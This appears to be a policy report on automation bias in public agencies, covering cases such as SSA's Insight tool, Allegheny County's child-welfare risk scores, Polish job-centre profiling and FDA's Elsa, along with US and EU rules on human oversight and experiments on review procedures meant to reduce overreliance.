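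The order matters because the judge has heard the witnesses and reached a view before Insight checks the draft. A drug reviewer who begins with an AI summary may read the evidence expecting it to match. Insight also offers no conclusion to copy, which makes commission errors less likely, and a mistaken flag is fairly easy to dismiss because the writer has the draft and the judge's instructions at hand. Omission errors are still possible, because writers who expect Insight to catch inconsistencies may proofread less carefully and miss the ones it doesn't flag, as medical students missed errors when prescribing alerts failed.

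In another project, SSA built a model that estimated the chance that a pending case would end in an award, so that staff could work on likely awards first. The agency hid the predictions from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing them. According to Glaze and colleagues, the model flagged about 10% of cases as likely awards, when only 2.5% to 3% usually ended fully in the claimant's favour. Even if it flagged every one of those, at least 70% of the flagged cases were mistakes. Because adjudicators never saw the predictions, the mistakes mainly affected which cases staff took first.

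SSA has published some promising figures on Insight, but they don't show whether it helps to run the tool only after writing one's own draft. The figures come from the appeals office, where analysts run Insight on a decision that a judge has already issued and then recommend whether to uphold it. Analysts are therefore checking someone else's work, and they may see Insight's flags before forming an opinion.

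The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) summarises a study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all analysts could use Insight. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, and those who did not recorded 0.7. Senior adjudicators sent back 12.6% of users' cases and 21.5% of non-users' cases for more work. Users' cases also took 4.7 fewer days.

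These differences could be large benefits, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and those who did may already have been more careful or faster. In a survey by the auditors, only 75 of the 204 appeals staff who had used the tool said it made them faster, while 66 noticed no change and 15 said it slowed them down. Adjudicators also used Insight about a quarter of the time, which may also explain the fall in returned cases, because an adjudicator who relies on the same flags as the analyst is less likely to notice what the analyst missed.

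The extra errors that users recorded were probably mostly real, since a separate study of two of the flags found them correct more than 86% of the time. Some users read beyond the flags, since one reported finding legal errors in a decision that Insight had passed. Another said Insight had caught problems he had missed. About 20% of all surveyed users thought the flags were inaccurate, which suggests they had checked at least some flags against the case.

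At the hearing offices, where Insight checks a draft before the judge issues it, the auditors could not determine whether it improved decisions or reduced the number the appeals office sent back. SSA had counted uses and flags but had not compared decisions written with and without the tool. Glaze and colleagues report that later internal studies linked Insight to better correction of problems during drafting, but say that formal evaluations are limited. The argument for having software check a draft after a person writes it therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how people work.

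The Social Security Administration (SSA) still uses AI to alert staff to problems so they can fix them before a case moves forward, according to its inventory of AI uses (Social Security Administration, 2024). It also plans to use AI to flag possible issues in the reasons given for disability decisions, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

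### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare call workers a risk score for each call. These workers hear allegations of abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would be the subject of another call or be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the worker saw a "mandatory" label and needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

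A technical fault then produced wrong scores in some cases. For example, database queries returned zeros instead of real counts, so a family with a long history could appear to have almost none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and what the workers did. The table gives their figures for the mandatory label.

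| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Deserved the label, before the county had the tool | 58% |
| Deserved the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Displayed the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed the label because of a wrong score | 57% |

Workers paid attention to the tool, since they investigated more of the highest-risk calls after it arrived. But they declined to investigate 34% of the calls that displayed the label, and 43% of those that displayed it by mistake, even though a supervisor had to approve each refusal.

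Workers did better still when the displayed score was too low, avoiding many omission errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Scores that were too high made little difference to workers' decisions outside the highest range.

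This is some of the best field evidence that officials can resist a faulty tool, but the workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's correct records, and they may have given that evidence more weight than the score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Workers still investigated 57% of the calls with a false label, but this isn't an error rate, because the score covers only part of what makes a call worrying and some of these calls would have deserved a visit anyway.

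De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of high-risk calls that workers investigated rose for both Black and White children, slightly more for White children. The share did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty. They did not find the unequal adherence that can deepen existing disparities.

The researchers think it probably helped that workers kept access to the original data and had learned to decide without a score. Workers who joined after 2016 might rely on the score more. The tool didn't explain its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

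### Why clerks in Poland rarely changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help a person could apply for. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer, each piece of data received a score from 0 to 8, and the total set the profile, according to GISWatch. A page from HIIG, a Berlin research institute, says 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third had less chance of getting help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

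Clerks could change the profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The figure is usually traced to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. It doesn't prove that clerks had come to approve profiles without scrutiny, though critics often cite it as proof and may be right about the clerks.

Let *e* be the share of classifications that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that a clerk notices, and *s* the share of noticed errors that the clerk goes on to change. If clerks never change a correct classification, the override rate is

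*e* × *d* × *s*.

Three invented job centres could all have a rate of 1%.

| Job centre | Wrong classifications (*e*) | Noticed (*d*) | Changed once noticed (*s*) | Override rate | Errors left, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful clerks | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Poor tool, trusting clerks | 20% | 5% | 100% | 1% | 19% |
| Poor tool, clerks under pressure | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 19% |

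Only the trusting clerks show automation bias. Those under pressure notice about half of the errors but leave most of them alone, perhaps because a change means extra paperwork or an awkward talk with a manager. Training them to spot mistakes would achieve very little, because even if they noticed every error, they would change only 2% of classifications, and 18% of cases would still be wrong. Their managers would have to make it easier to disagree with the recommendations.

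Pressure to comply would explain Polish clerks' deference to automated profiling at least as well as trust would. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. People who think a tool is useless are unlikely to defer to it because they trust it. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, policy-makers had promoted the tool's numbers as "objective" and contrasted them with the "subjective" judgement of front-line officials. A clerk who overrode a profile was therefore using the kind of judgement the reform was supposed to stop. Clerks who considered profiling pointless may also have seen no reason to challenge the results.

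The tool may have been accurate, but nobody has shown that it was. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the algorithms misleading?), point out that because access to such algorithms is restricted, it is often unknown whether the models were applied correctly or used reliable data. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies that arose when officials turned Polish labour law into an algorithm. If the software departs from the law, a clerk who follows instructions exactly can still apply the wrong rule.

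The recorded rate may also miss some disagreement. One interview question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different answer, and the system would have recorded no override. The same could happen in drug review if a medical officer who dislikes a summary rewords the request until the tool produces a better one. The log would show an accepted output, although the officer had rejected the earlier ones.

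High override rates are just as hard to interpret. Allegheny's call workers overrode a third of mandatory labels, and they seem to have used good information when they did. Boston's restaurant inspectors also departed often from a ranking, but their results didn't improve.

### Benefit scandals and the officials who were missing

Much of the harm from large failures in benefit systems had causes other than automation bias, although discussions of automation bias often cite these failures. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that falsely accused thousands of people of fraud, some of whom reported fines as high as $100,000. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives it as an example of software deciding claims without human review. The mistake was leaving people out of the decision, so there was no official who could defer to the software.

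Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, worked without AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives them an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, so the system would flag them for hiding income and send them a demand for repayment.

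This was mainly a failure of law and policy. Averaged income was not proper evidence of a debt, as the government conceded in court in 2019. A clerk who did the calculation by hand would have reached the same false result. The scheme also removed staff who had previously looked into such discrepancies and left benefit recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Officials defended the policy and kept it going despite warnings, which is different from accepting a recommendation without checking it.

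The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a more mixed case. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. Its harshest practice came from its reading of the law, which meant a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small gap in its paperwork. A risk model selected some applications for a manual check, and its use of nationality as an input was a design fault. Staff had also singled out some groups of parents without the model.

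Officials may have deferred to the score when they checked cases manually. According to Amnesty International, they were not told why a score was high. They could only look for anything wrong, and the rules were so strict that they would often find something. The score would then seem justified, even if low-scoring families had made just as many mistakes. But nobody appears to have measured how often officials accepted a score that the evidence contradicted, so the affair is weak evidence of how common automation bias is.

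### What applies to drug and food agencies

The Allegheny result depended on workers having information that the score did not take into account. FDA drug reviewers are in a fairly good position because they have the company's patient data, but checking it takes longer than looking up a family's records, and they have to suspect a problem before they start. An import reviewer has mostly the broker's data and the firm's history, which the risk score is also based on. Unless the reviewer orders a laboratory test, they have little evidence to contradict the score.

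Allegheny's workers and FDA reviewers are more directly comparable in their experience. Allegheny's workers had done the job without a score, and most FDA reviewers hired before 2025 had done theirs without Elsa. An agency that found its reviewers good at catching errors in 2026 therefore could not assume that their successors would be as good.

An agency can learn faster when it has more cases to compare. SSA's appeals office had 50,000 within five months. FDA approved 26 novel products in the first half of 2026, far too few to reveal a modest change in the quality of decisions, so a drug centre would have to study smaller units, such as individual statements in reviews. Import screening has many cases, but FDA examines very few of them.

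Appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because nobody appeals a decision in their own favour. A person who is refused disability benefits can usually go through four levels of review, ending in the federal courts. Drug companies and importers will likewise contest a refusal but not a mistaken approval or release. Patents are a little different because a competitor can challenge one in court, although the challenge can come long after the examiner has moved on to other work. GAO's *Intellectual Property* cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid, though litigated patents aren't a random sample of all patents.

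When a call worker in Allegheny County chose to investigate, a social worker visited the family, so the county soon had some evidence about that choice. It learned much less about the calls that workers chose not to investigate. Food agencies likewise learn little about the shipments they release, and drug reviewers usually wait much longer than the county did to learn of a mistake.

SSA partly addresses the problem of favourable decisions that nobody appeals by reviewing some of them at random before paying the claimant. In fiscal years 2014 and 2015, it reviewed 1.6% of the awards made at hearings. The same share of food imports would be about 240,000 shipments a year, more than FDA now physically inspects for any reason. For new drugs, it would be less than one approval a year, but repeating a single review could occupy a team of specialists for months.

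## Laws and policies that govern agencies' own use of AI

US agencies that use AI must follow a White House memorandum, along with much older law on how officials reach and explain decisions. Whether the strictest duties apply depends on how an agency classifies its own tool. The article of the European Union's AI Act that mentions automation bias probably doesn't apply to the assessment of medicines or food.

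### High-impact AI under memorandum M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal agencies for the White House. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The full definition includes effects on human health.

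Agencies must presume that listed uses of AI are high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The list includes safety-critical functions of "food safety mechanisms" but not the review of drug applications. The list isn't exhaustive, and approving a drug affects health, so Elsa's status depends on whether its output is a principal basis for reviewers' decisions. It is unclear from FDA's announcements how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has classified Elsa.

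FDA could argue that Elsa falls below the threshold because experts verify its output and make the decisions. Human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, but a footnote in the memorandum lets an agency conclude that AI used along the way to a decision is not a principal basis for it. Whether that is true depends on how staff use the tool. A summary is an aid if a medical officer compares it with the patient data, but the same summary becomes the basis for the review if the officer copies it unread. An agency that assumes its staff check the output will conclude that it doesn't need the safeguards, which include the training and oversight meant to ensure that they check.

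Other agencies already read the definition of high-impact AI narrowly. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category. FDA would have an easier case for excluding AI used in drug review, because OMB's list includes pre-employment screening but not drug review.

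For food imports, coverage also depends on M-25-21's definition of AI, which excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. This would exempt PREDICT if it is only a set of conditional rules, and would fit FDA's statement that PREDICT does not use AI. The memorandum does cover the boosted-tree models from the seafood pilots, because they learn from data. If such a model largely determines which shipments officers test, FDA would struggle to argue that it is not a principal basis for a food safety decision.

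### The minimum practices and the ways around them

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met seven minimum practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and likely effects, and compare the benefits with existing processes |
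| Monitoring | Look for adverse effects after deployment, including those that follow a change in the software or its use |
| Training | Train and assess operators periodically, on the particular system, so that they can interpret and act on its output |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeal | Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
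| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they report |

The impact assessment is the most demanding of these. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The comparison with existing processes could prompt an agency to measure how many errors reviewers make with and without AI. But OMB accepts "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an agency might be able to meet the requirement with a few paragraphs about faster reading, without measuring errors.

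M-25-21 does not mention automation bias. The 2024 memorandum it replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave automation bias as an example of a problem that operator training should combat. M-25-21's wording on training is broad enough to include automation bias, but an agency could comply with a course that covers only how to write prompts.

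Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The exemption is sensible because an agency can't test a tool under working conditions without using it. But OMB sets no maximum scale or duration, and FDA calls many of its uses pilots, including one-day inspections and the cancer specialists' prompt library.

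A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find, in writing, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency short of reviewers might cite the second reason. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify it again every year and publish a summary. An agency must also publish a summary when it decides that a use on the list of those presumed to be high-impact is not. It does not have to explain its decisions about uses that were never on the list, so the public may never learn why HHS did or did not classify Elsa as high-impact.

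Agencies are supposed to list even tools outside the high-impact category in their annual inventories, and they were supposed to write a policy on generative AI by the end of 2025. Outsiders have little power to enforce these requirements because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. A company whose application FDA refused could not sue the agency for skipping an impact assessment. OMB can demand documents, but its director also wants agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI.

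### Executive Order 14434 and FDA's two councils

M-25-21 appears to remain in force after Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order's full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to change earlier documents and leaves OMB's functions intact. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technology that existing law covers. FDA has confirmed that its earlier guidance and regulations stay in effect as written and that the order creates no new requirements for companies.

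The scope could still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the abilities of the newest systems. If Congress limited the term to the most powerful models and then rewrote other laws to match, those laws could stop covering older tools such as import risk models. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence law, so its scope would change only if Congress amended that law or OMB revised the memorandum.

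In November 2026, FDA described its two AI councils as an external policy council and an internal operations council, according to National Law Review. These are probably the same councils that FDA announced on 28 August 2025 (Karlin-Smith, 2025, *New US FDA AI Councils Will Focus On Internal, External Policy*). Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) described plans for one council on FDA's own use of AI and another on AI in the products it regulates.

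Only the internal council would normally deal with a reviewer's use of Elsa. The council could be valuable if it can require a test of reviewers' errors or suspend a faulty tool, but FDA's description does not show that it has either power. Jared Seehafer's position as deputy commissioner may matter more. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) notes that a deputy commissioner ranks above the directors of the drug and biologics centres, so he may be able to set one rule for both.

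### Who decides on a drug, and what goes in the file

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs. The secretary has delegated this power to the FDA commissioner, and commissioners have passed most of it on to officials in the agency's centres. Nobody has delegated it to software, so a company could challenge a refusal that a program issued by itself, on the grounds that no authorised person had made it.

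The law is less clear about how much of the evidence the deciding official must read. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over fees at a livestock market, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The official had to consider the evidence personally, though subordinates could sift and analyse it first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said lawyers should not have been allowed to question the agriculture secretary about how he had studied the record. Officials must therefore consider the evidence, but outsiders can seldom find out whether they did. The *Morgan* cases involved formal hearings, which most drug applications never reach. No court appears to have decided whether an AI summary can replace a subordinate's analysis.

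FDA's regulations require staff to document the basis for a significant decision, including the relevant evaluations and reviews, the recommendations of individual employees, and any serious disagreements. Authors must date and sign their documents. In 2007, Congress added that a scientific review counts as the reviewer's work and that neither the reviewer nor a manager may alter it once it is final. A medical officer who pastes a paragraph from Elsa into a signed review is therefore that paragraph's legal author.

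These rules predate language models and do not expressly require staff to keep prompts or outputs. If Elsa calculated a figure that a reviewer relied on, the calculation arguably belongs in the file as a relevant evaluation. If it suggested wording that the reviewer rewrote, FDA could call the output a draft. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed agencies to leave privileged internal deliberations out of the record they give a court. The company might therefore never see FDA's audit trail, even if it shows which table Elsa retrieved.

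### An unverified summary in court

Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that if FDA used AI in a decision, it might be impossible to tell from the record how the agency had reached it. His firm's *FDA advances AI-powered review of medical product applications* (2025) adds that companies might not learn how much AI influenced a refusal, might struggle to contest the reasoning behind it without seeing the AI's output, and might face reviewers who do not understand the tool's methods. These concerns are reasonable, but they are lawyers' forecasts, and no court seems to have ruled on an FDA decision that relied on a language model.

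A judge reviewing an agency decision that relied on AI would probably begin with the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that a decision is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges look at the reasons the agency gave and the evidence it had, so they do not need to know how a language model works to see that a sentence in a review contradicts a table in the application.

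Suppose FDA refuses to approve a drug because a review reports nine cases of serious liver injury, a number the medical officer copied from an AI summary without checking. If the application shows nine cases, the refusal will probably stand because the evidence supports it. If there were only three and the refusal depended on the difference, a court would probably send the decision back to the agency. If there were three but the drug had also failed its main trial, the mistake might be harmless, and courts must take that into account.

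The law thus corrects wrong statements that affect the result, but it rarely addresses a reviewer's failure to check them. Judges presume that officials did their work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and they defer heavily to agencies on scientific questions. A company could make a good argument that FDA deserves less deference when its experts did not use their expertise, but it would first have to prove what the reviewer did.

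Mistaken approvals are even less likely to reach a court, because outsiders often lack the right to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who objected to the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone could not challenge them, because the decisions had not injured the doctors themselves. If a summary left out six cases of liver injury and the agency mistakenly approved the drug as a result, the approval could therefore escape court review.

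According to the law firm Skadden, FDA officials at the 2026 conference acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters and untitled letters (a milder kind) about drug advertising, although the agency had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement or external communications. Skadden advises companies to check such letters for signs that AI analysis went out without human review. A company that spots an invented claim can point it out in its reply, so this error is easier to correct than one inside a long drug review.

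### Keeping companies' data apart

Drug applications contain trade secrets, such as manufacturing methods and the results of unpublished trials. The law bars FDA from revealing them to outsiders, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to do so without authorisation. FDA also generally keeps the existence of an unapproved application secret unless the company has made it public.

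When answering public records requests, FDA staff now use Elsa to help determine whether a company has acknowledged an application. If Elsa mixes up press releases about two different drugs and staff rely on its answer, FDA could disclose a secret and be unable to undo the disclosure.

It is harder to say whether FDA may use one company's data in reviewing another's application. Skadden describes a firm rule that FDA may not look at one company's application to inform its review of another's. Hogan Lovells writes more cautiously that FDA's authority to rely on data the applicant neither owns nor has permission to use "may be limited" to certain kinds of application, such as those for copies of biological medicines and for new drugs whose makers rely partly on others' studies.

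The cautious version is closer to how FDA works. In 2004, after pooling data from several companies' antidepressant trials, the agency required all antidepressants to carry a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. Few people would want FDA to ignore a danger because the evidence was spread across nine files. But protecting patients from a shared risk is different from using a rival's unpublished trial to approve a drug whose maker has not run its own.

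FDA's main assurance is that Elsa does not train on data that companies submit. This prevents the model from learning a trade secret and later revealing it, but it does not cover retrieval, in which Elsa reads a confidential document to answer a reviewer's question. For retrieval, FDA relies on access controls and the audit trail. Skadden reports that the controls limit which data each FDA centre can access. However, two companies developing drugs for the same disease will often have applications in the same centre, perhaps with the same reviewer.

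For example, a reviewer assessing one company's drug might ask Elsa whether a change in liver enzymes is common with that type of drug. Elsa could find a rival's unpublished study that traced the problem to an impurity, and the reviewer might then ask the first company to test for that impurity. The request would reveal something the rival spent years learning. Skadden warns that neither company would know this had happened, and the reviewer might not realise it either.

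Reviewers have always carried knowledge from one file to the next, but the older systems made it slow to search all the files at once. Skadden notes that some of the separation between files existed only because those systems were clumsy, and HALO removes that obstacle. FDA could restrict each query to one application unless the reviewer records a reason to look further. This would also let the reviewer know which company's data an answer came from.

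### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

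Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), criticise this approach for putting the duty mainly on developers, when working conditions also cause automation bias. They also question whether awareness is the right requirement. Training in critical evaluation did not prevent errors among the Pakistani doctors in the ChatGPT trial. A developer could comply with Article 14 by supplying a clear warning and a working override button, even if the assessor has no time to use them.

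Article 14 may have little practical effect on medicines and food agencies, because it applies only to high-risk AI. The Act's high-risk list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration, but not the assessment of medicines or food risks. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, but software that summarises an application for an assessor is not part of any such product. Scientific Explorer, PhaVAI and the literature tools therefore appear to fall outside Article 14.

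An AI tool that helps police decide whether a particular trader has committed food fraud might be high-risk, because law enforcement is one of the Act's listed areas. But the Act's preamble excludes tools intended for customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category, so ordinary import screening would probably not be high-risk. Even in a listed area, a system can avoid the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A search tool would probably qualify for that exception.

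The European Commission can add uses to the list only within the eight existing areas, so adding medicines assessment would require new legislation. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EMA's non-binding principles will guide assessors until then, and probably afterwards.

Older EU law may do more to make agencies check AI output. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a case about import duty on a scientific microscope, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority with technical discretion must examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, and give adequate reasons. The Commission had always followed the opinion of a group of experts because it had no other source of information about the equipment. The Court annulled the Commission's decision, partly because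 the group lacked the necessary scientific knowledge.

A lawyer could use this case against an agency that always accepted a tool's output and had no other source. This is a prediction, because the Court was considering a committee, not software. The case would also apply poorly where assessors have the company's full application. But unlike most US case law, it gives a court a reason to ask whether the authority had any means of judging the advice it followed.

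### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require such oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, others required officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They defer to wrong algorithmic advice, override good advice and often fail to tell the two apart.

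He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise that a human will check makes a doubtful tool easier to adopt and lets the agency and the developer blame the official who approved its output when it fails. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In drug review, this could be a medical officer who had an afternoon to check a 500-page summary, signed the review, and is blamed when patients fall ill.

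Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

Defenders of human oversight reply that a named official preserves accountability even when the official makes mistakes. A company can ask the official for reasons, a supervisor can overrule them, Congress can call them to testify, and a court can compare their explanation with the evidence. Michigan's automated unemployment system had no such official. Green's account of human ability may also be too pessimistic for some settings. In Allegheny County, for example, call workers had information of their own and corrected many scores that were too low.

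The reply is a good reason to keep the official's signature, but it does not address Green's main complaint. Accountability determines who must explain an error once someone finds it, which in drug review may take years. It doesn't show that the official could have caught the error beforehand. An agency can accept both arguments if it keeps a named decision-maker and is also required to prove that its checks work.

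M-25-21 provides some accountability by requiring whoever accepts the risk of a high-impact tool to sign for it. This attaches a name to the decision to deploy the tool as well as to each use, although OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept such risks. The reviewer of the impact assessment works for the same agency, the public has no vote, and these requirements apply only if the agency classifies the tool as high-impact.

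## Review procedures proposed against automation bias, and how well they work

Ben Green proposes that agencies prove human oversight works before relying on it. Researchers have tested several procedures that might help, mostly on doctors and online workers in sessions of an hour or less. In some experiments, making people think before they accept advice reduced but did not eliminate the damage from wrong advice. Giving people more information, such as an explanation or a citation, has had mixed results.

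### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer can record a judgment before seeing the tool's output. In drug review, a medical officer might count the serious liver injuries in the patient data and enter the number before Elsa displays its summary, then explain any later change. An import reviewer could choose "release" or "examine" based on the shipment's papers before seeing the risk score. The Social Security Administration's Insight follows a similar order, checking a draft that a person has already written.

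Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters if doctors consult AI before or after writing their own answers. In their randomised trial, 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, while those who wrote their own answers, consulted the AI and then revised scored 82%. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

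These results don't favour judging first, but it should help most when the tool is wrong, and the trial didn't test how well people resist bad advice. The AI alone scored about 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy.

The trial also found that doctors' answers can influence the AI. Doctors who judged the case before using the AI then pasted in their answers, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it was not given them. A reviewer who misjudges a liver signal and shares that view with Elsa could therefore get false confirmation. An agency should keep the reviewer's answer out of the prompt until the tool has produced its own.

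Judging first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, which was not a significant difference. When Everett and colleagues excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, it took 723 seconds, or 15% longer, and the difference was significant. Judging first would add much more time in drug review, because reviewers would have to read the evidence that the summary was supposed to save them from reading. An agency could limit the procedure to the few questions that decide an approval, such as whether the main trial met its goal.

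### Prompts that force deliberation

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and make a person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

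The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient. The middle column is a calculation from the other two.

| Group | AI was wrong | AI was right (calculated) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| AI with a forcing step | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than waiting for it.

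Forcing people to think did not improve accuracy across all questions. In the calculated column, people who had to think also appear to have rejected slightly more correct advice. If that small loss is real, forcing would lower total accuracy with any tool that errs in fewer than about 21% of cases. An agency might still want it, because missing a case of liver failure is far worse than making several unnecessary corrections.

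People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on the questions where the AI was wrong, so an agency that chooses a design by staff survey may end up with one that protects poorly against AI errors. On the full task, which included choosing the substitute, only people who enjoy mental effort benefited significantly from forcing.

A later experiment also found that people don't always prefer the procedure that works best. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who reviewed both an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort, but participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both kinds of question seemed no better,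 and possibly worse.

This experiment is relevant to the agents that FDA staff can now build in Elsa. Before an agent extracts liver results from an application, the reviewer could have to identify the assumptions in the agent's plan, such as that the table it found is the latest version. This could catch a mistake that would not be visible in the finished paragraph.

A 30-second wait adds almost no time to a drug review that lasts months, but an import reviewer who handled 200 shipments a day (an invented figure) would lose an hour and 40 minutes daily. Forcing steps may also become less effective with repetition. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment worked for 15 minutes on average, and an official who has seen the same pause for a year may use it to do other work.

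### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations meant to help people notice faulty reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), an earlier experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

By contrast, step-by-step explanations appear to have helped in a trial with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave some of the radiologists GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation and others a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The second group was 7.2 points more accurate, and the researchers concluded that the reasoning helped doctors correct the model's errors.

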